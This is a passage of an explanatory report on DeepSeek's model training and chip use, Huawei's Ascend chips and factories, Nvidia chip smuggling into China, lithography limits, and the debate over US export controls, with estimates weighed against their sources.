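The Chinese site Mydrivers offered two other explanations, which TrendForce summarised. One was that R2 needed much more data than R1, and the data available in China was of low quality. The other was that a severe shortage of high-end chips slowed training. In June, Reuters had given a third explanation, that Liang was not satisfied with R2's performance.

These explanations mostly fit with the FT's. A shortage of Nvidia chips would have given DeepSeek a reason to try Ascend even without official pressure. Liang could have been unhappy with R2 because the failed runs had taken months that his staff needed to improve it. Poor data is the only real alternative, since it would have delayed R2 on any chip, but Mydrivers is not a strong source for it. Mydrivers claimed that R1 had used OpenAI's data, though DeepSeek denies doing this for V3. It also claimed that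 DeepSeek's "usage rate" had dropped from 50% to 3%, without making clear what the percentages measured.

DeepSeek never released a model called R2 and instead built reasoning into its main models, starting with V3.1. That model and its December 2025 successor, V3.2, were both developed from V3, so DeepSeek went 16 months without releasing a large model trained from scratch. A failed training run would explain such a gap, although Huawei's chips may not have caused all of it.

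### V4 runs on Ascend, but what trained it?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Huawei said its entire line of Ascend "supernodes", large groups of linked chips, supported the model. This was a success for Huawei, and running models on its chips was the part of the plan that DeepSeek had kept in 2025. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the consultancy Omdia, said it showed that "top Chinese AI models can now run on Chinese hardware". Earlier that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei first.

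A model that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips was not necessarily trained on them, though reports of a model "tailored for Huawei chips" make the two easy to confuse. DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it had used for training. Huawei said its chips had been used for some of the training, according to Baptista and colleagues. US officials alleged that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, but published no technical evidence.

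In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue presented evidence that Chinese developers had used these chips. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random numbers. The chip's processor cores share this job, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original arrangement, which anyone can look for in an open-weight model.

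DePue searched for the combination of chip and random starting point that best reproduced those traces. V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, as expected. The smaller version of V4 matched the 148 cores of a B200 or B300, and the larger one matched the 152 cores of a GB200 or GB300. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. In a search this large, a chance match could reach about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models he identified was at least 49 sigma.

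The test identifies only the chip that created the model's starting numbers. A developer could then move the model to other chips for training, but it is hard to see why DeepSeek would use scarce Blackwells for a task that takes minutes and Ascend for one that takes months. DeepSeek very probably did most of the training on Nvidia chips. Huawei could still be telling the truth about "some" of it, for example if DeepSeek used Ascend for part of the fine-tuning.

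The test can't show where the chips were. They may have been in a foreign data centre, where renting them was still generally legal in April 2026, so V4 is not proof of smuggling.

This is good support for the August 2025 story, since DeepSeek was apparently still training on Nvidia chips and using Ascend for inference. It is not direct evidence of the failed run. DeepSeek might never have tried to train V4 mainly on Ascend, and no one has published records from the R2 attempt.

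Gupta's prediction has also held up fairly well. According to Unemployment Labs, Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no sign of Nvidia chips in it. Meituan's description doesn't name Huawei, but it suggests that a Chinese company can now train a large model without Nvidia.

### DeepSeek in late 2026

DeepSeek had lost its lead in China as domestic rivals improved, and V4 did not restore it, though the model did help the company abroad. In mid-May, DeepSeek became the most used provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose between models, partly because of its low prices. The larger V4 model cost about a thirty-fifth as much per output token as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder.

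Liang also began to take outside money, which he had long refused to do. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the first cheque had come from the Chinese government. By the time the round closed in June, the state's AI fund was one of several investors. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. The other investors had to invest through a partnership he managed, which gave them little control over the company. Most of them could not sell for five years, according to the investment research site Sacra. Liang told them that he would put research ahead of short-term profit.

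In July DeepSeek told investors that it was suspending its second funding round, days after comments on US-Chinese competition, which many people attributed to Liang, went viral, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The round went ahead in the autumn and raised 105.5 billion yuan, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.

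The second round's reported valuation of $90 billion can be checked against public records. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan, according to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page. The new investors therefore received 17.4% of the company. If they paid 105.5 billion yuan for that stake, the whole company was worth about 605 billion yuan, or roughly $90 billion.

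DeepSeek has raised about $23 billion but is still short of computing power. When R1 became popular in early 2025, the company had to temporarily stop accepting new users, probably for lack of chips, although it blamed cyberattacks. In November 2026 it closed chats that had been inactive for more than seven days and reduced how much text a user could enter at once, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026). The new US rule on rented chips will probably make the shortage worse.

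Most of DeepSeek's efforts to depend less on Nvidia concern inference. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek developing its own AI chip* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story based on inside sources, the company is developing its own inference chip, which could also reduce its need for Huawei's. On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. By DeepSeek's own measurements, the system typically begins an answer in 0.28 seconds and then produces 138 tokens a second.

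DeepSeek also plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of the same Ascend chips, Bloomberg reported in September. Huawei markets the 950DT for training as well as inference, so DeepSeek may use the site to try again to train a model on Huawei chips, which it could not do in 2025.

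## 2025 and 2026: smuggled Nvidia chips and China's own chip industry

Chinese developers that can't legally buy or rent enough Nvidia chips can turn to smuggled chips or ones made in China. Olcott reported on both in 2025. In July, she and Zijing Wu described a black market that flourished after Washington blocked sales of the H20 in April, and put the smuggling at $1 billion or more in three months.

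The B200 was the most popular chip and the easiest to find. Distributors began selling it in May to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups, according to Export Compliance Daily. PC Gamer reports that the sellers came from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces and also offered H100s and H200s. A ready-to-install rack the size of a large suitcase cost about $489,000, roughly 50% more than similar products in the United States. Some sellers advertised on social media and offered to test the chips. They could do so openly because the trade breaks American law but not Chinese law.

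### What the $1 billion shows

Wu and Olcott's estimate drew on sales contracts, filings and interviews. A contract is good evidence that someone agreed to sell chips at a certain price, but weaker evidence that the chips arrived. One rack may pass through two or three distributors, and adding up their contracts would count it more than once. But the reporters can't have seen every deal, which is presumably why they wrote "at least". The evidence shows a large, organised trade, but the true total could be well above or below $1 billion.

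Nvidia legally sold $17.1 billion in China in its 2025 fiscal year, mostly H20s, according to *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, a 2026 Financial Times story by Wu. That is about $4.3 billion every three months. The smuggled chips were worth a little under a quarter of that, or about a sixth at American prices.

The smuggled chips and the lost H20 sales are much closer in computing power than in dollars. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same computation. It estimates that $1 billion bought about 24,000 smuggled chips, equal to 44,000 H100s. By its figures for legal imports, $4.3 billion of H20s would equal about 52,000 H100s. So smugglers may have replaced most of the computing power China lost when H20 sales stopped, though this measure understates the H20's value for inference.

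Epoch AI also estimated how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It started with known cases of chips that went missing outside China and allowed for undetected ones. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by how much each one sold. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total AI computing power.

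The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If these are 80% of the trade, the total is about 375,000, and if they are 10%, it is about 3 million. Both totals are before excluding any false allegations and chips that never reached China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

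Wu and Olcott's $1 billion figure looks conservative beside these numbers. Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 120,000 a quarter, nearly three times what their figure implies. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI used Wu and Olcott's report that one seller, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million of chips when it decided how much a single seller could handle.

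### Prosecutors, and Nvidia's change of position

The best independent support for Wu and Olcott's total comes from a US criminal case. The Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. Epoch AI reports that, according to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. That is half of Wu and Olcott's total, from one alleged scheme over a shorter period. The two figures may include some of the same servers, since Supermicro products appeared repeatedly in the FT story. The FT had found no sign that Supermicro knew its products were going to China.

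In May 2025, when the AI company Anthropic warned of chip smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales". In July Nvidia repeated its denial to the FT and told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). That may well be true, but a company that cannot legally buy a B200 might accept the inefficiency.

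On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

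Huang also described Nvidia's concerns about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. He had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed later resisted Nvidia's attempts to check some of the chips in its data centres, and in June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to this large customer because of its concerns. About a month later, Nvidia told the FT that there was no evidence of diversion. The statement gave readers a misleading picture of what Nvidia suspected, though it may have been literally true. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

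The testimony supports the FT's claim that chips were being smuggled. It doesn't confirm the $1 billion figure, which depends much more on the contracts and the Supermicro case.

### Why factories limit supply

Huawei can design a decent AI chip, but it can sell only as many as a factory can make. The hardest part of making chips is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A modern 7-nanometre chip (the number names a generation of technology) goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026).

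Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. Chinese factories instead use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The better ones, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern.

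A factory can print finer details than a DUV machine can print in one exposure by splitting a dense pattern into two, three or four sparser ones and printing them one after another. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes more machine time, and each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the previous ones.

Multi-patterning lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, because each extra exposure is another chance to damage a chip. Suppose each exposure has a 98% chance of leaving a chip undamaged. With 12 critical layers and one exposure per layer, 0.98¹², or 78%, of the chips are undamaged. With four exposures per layer, there are 48 exposures, and only 0.98⁴⁸, or 38%, are undamaged. Real factories also have many other sources of defects.

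*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the 7-nanometre yield of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, below 50%, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. If a wafer has room for 70 large AI chips, TSMC gets 63 good ones and SMIC gets fewer than 35, though SMIC uses roughly the same materials and more machine time. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process.

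### Huawei's factories and ASML's old machines

Olcott reported in January 2025 that Huawei was pitching its Ascend chips to Chinese companies for inference, where the chips' weaknesses matter less. This strategy has worked well. Wu reported in 2026 that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, mostly from a new processor it was marketing for inference. Huawei was still pursuing training too. According to Blablová and Rahman, it was sending engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move training code from Nvidia's software to Huawei's.

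In May 2025 the FT reported that Huawei had its own 7-nanometre production line in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes three new plants there, one run by Huawei and the others by two closely linked companies, the equipment maker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure. The FT used satellite images from 2022 and 2025, visits to the site and sources close to the manufacturers. The images are strong evidence that someone built a large complex in three years, but they can't show who controls each building or how many working chips the plants produce, so those claims depend on the sources.

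heise wrote that the plant ended Huawei's reliance on contract manufacturers, which was premature. A year later, Wu reported that SMIC still made most of Huawei's AI chips. Two more plants for Huawei were due to open in late 2026. This broadly fits an August 2025 FT story, summarised in investingLive's *ICYMI* (2025), which said that one plant for Huawei's AI processors could start as soon as the end of 2025 and two more would follow in 2026. The same story said Chinese chipmakers wanted to triple the country's AI chip output in 2026.

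On 19 December 2025, Olcott reported that existing Chinese factories were getting more from old equipment. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* lists her as the story's sole author. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, the factories had improved their ASML immersion machines with better wafer stages (which hold and move the wafer), optics and sensors. Some parts came from dismantled machines abroad. Independent engineers installed the parts because the export rules let ASML do basic maintenance but not major upgrades.

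A better stage aligns exposures more accurately, which raises the yield. An increase from 40% to 50% would give a factory a quarter more working chips without new machines. This makes the story plausible, but its sources were unnamed, and no factory has published figures from before and after an upgrade.

It also complicates a popular proposal in Washington to ban ASML from servicing its machines in China. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance these machines need, and that stopping it would seriously degrade them within a year. If independent engineers can replace a wafer stage, they can probably do some of the maintenance too, and a ban would do less damage than CNAS expects.

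Lithography may not be the tightest limit. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, enough for several million 7-nanometre wafers. Huawei's 2026 target is 1.6 million dies (pieces of silicon, two of which go into some Ascend chips). At 30 good dies per wafer, that would take only about 53,000 wafers, though Huawei gets only part of the machines' time because they also make chips for phones and other products. Upgrading ASML's machines would not help with the fast memory and complex packaging that AI chips also need, both of which Fedasiuk and Torres count among China's bottlenecks.

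### How much computing power China makes

Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but most contained dies that TSMC had already made, so the total overstates what Chinese factories produced. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC shipped more than 2 million of these dies to Huawei shell companies after the export controls began. As that stock runs out, Huawei's 2026 output is a better measure of what China can make itself.

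In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. That gives Huawei about 1/28 of Nvidia's total computing power, which they round to 1/25. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

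The same estimates show how much smuggling matters. Huawei's chip has half the computing power of an H100, so 1.5 million of them are equivalent to 750,000 H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is nearly two-thirds of that.

The growth in Huawei's output fits Olcott's account of factories getting more from their machines, but it could also come from new plants. China may eventually need fewer old ASML machines. In 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company was leading an effort to mass-produce Chinese immersion machines, and ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days, according to Euronext. China also reportedly has an EUV prototype, but CNAS says it won't be commercially viable before 2030.

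### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

The Chinese government has also kept Nvidia chips out. In September 2025 the FT reported that the CAC, China's internet regulator, had told leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. By then an official investigation into the security of Nvidia's H20 chip had led to what the South China Morning Post later described as a de facto import ban.

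Wu's 2026 story explains why Nvidia had still not delivered any H200s months after Washington approved them. Beijing had told companies to support Chinese chipmakers and use Nvidia chips only abroad, while Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only in China. No buyer could satisfy both governments, and the chips couldn't clear Chinese customs. One unnamed person described the two rules, while two confirmed that no H200s had shipped. Ben's Bites' *Sources* lists only Wu in the byline, and the FT credited Cheng Leng and Demetri Sevastopulo, but not Olcott, with additional reporting.

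### Have the controls failed?

In May 2025 Huang told Olcott that the controls had failed, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang has a commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's profits. A chip's usefulness depends on its software, and Nvidia's Cuda had a 12-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, Cann, which developers still complain is hard to use. Each company that has to use Huawei's Ascend chips helps Huawei find the faults and helps pay for its next chip. If Chinese open-weight models then run best on Huawei's hardware, customers in other countries may buy it too.

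Huawei's sales support this argument. *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has credited the US bans with helping China's chip industry grow. However, Xu would be unlikely to say that the bans were working even if they were.

Nvidia's share has apparently kept falling. It was 34% in the first half of 2026, against Huawei's 28%, according to *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary by the investment firm AdValorem of a Reuters report on figures from the research company IDC. These figures include 678,000 Nvidia chips, which is hard to reconcile with Wu's report unless most were weaker products or old stock. They also count weak and strong chips equally. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) distinguishes overall share from use in training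 the most advanced models, and Wu's sources said DeepSeek had done most of V4's training on Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's market share in China is a poor test of the controls, because it was bound to fall once Washington forbade the company to sell its best chips there. Defenders of the controls care about how much computing power China has, and China is far behind on that measure. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is falling further behind because of the controls. The 50% premium on smuggled racks also suggests that the controls make good chips scarcer and more expensive in China, even when they fail to keep them out.

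Huang's argument also assumes that China would buy American chips if it could, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 counts against this. Huang could reply that the controls led Beijing to avoid depending on Nvidia. They probably did make Beijing more determined to avoid it, but CNAS points out that China had been trying to build its own AI industry for more than a decade.

The strongest evidence for defenders of export controls concerns chipmaking machines more than chips. Without EUV lithography machines, Huawei can't easily turn more customers and money into better chips. Someone could therefore accept much of Huang's argument and support selling Nvidia chips to China to take customers from Huawei, but still want tighter limits on lithography machines to make it harder for Huawei to produce its own chips. CNAS also wants tighter limits on the machines, but it warns that these would reduce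 sales for companies like ASML and invite Chinese retaliation. ASML made more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024.

Within the Trump administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also disagree about how strict the chip controls should be, according to *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026). The Treasury and the White House wrote the November 2026 rules on sales to third countries, although the Commerce Department normally oversees chip exports.
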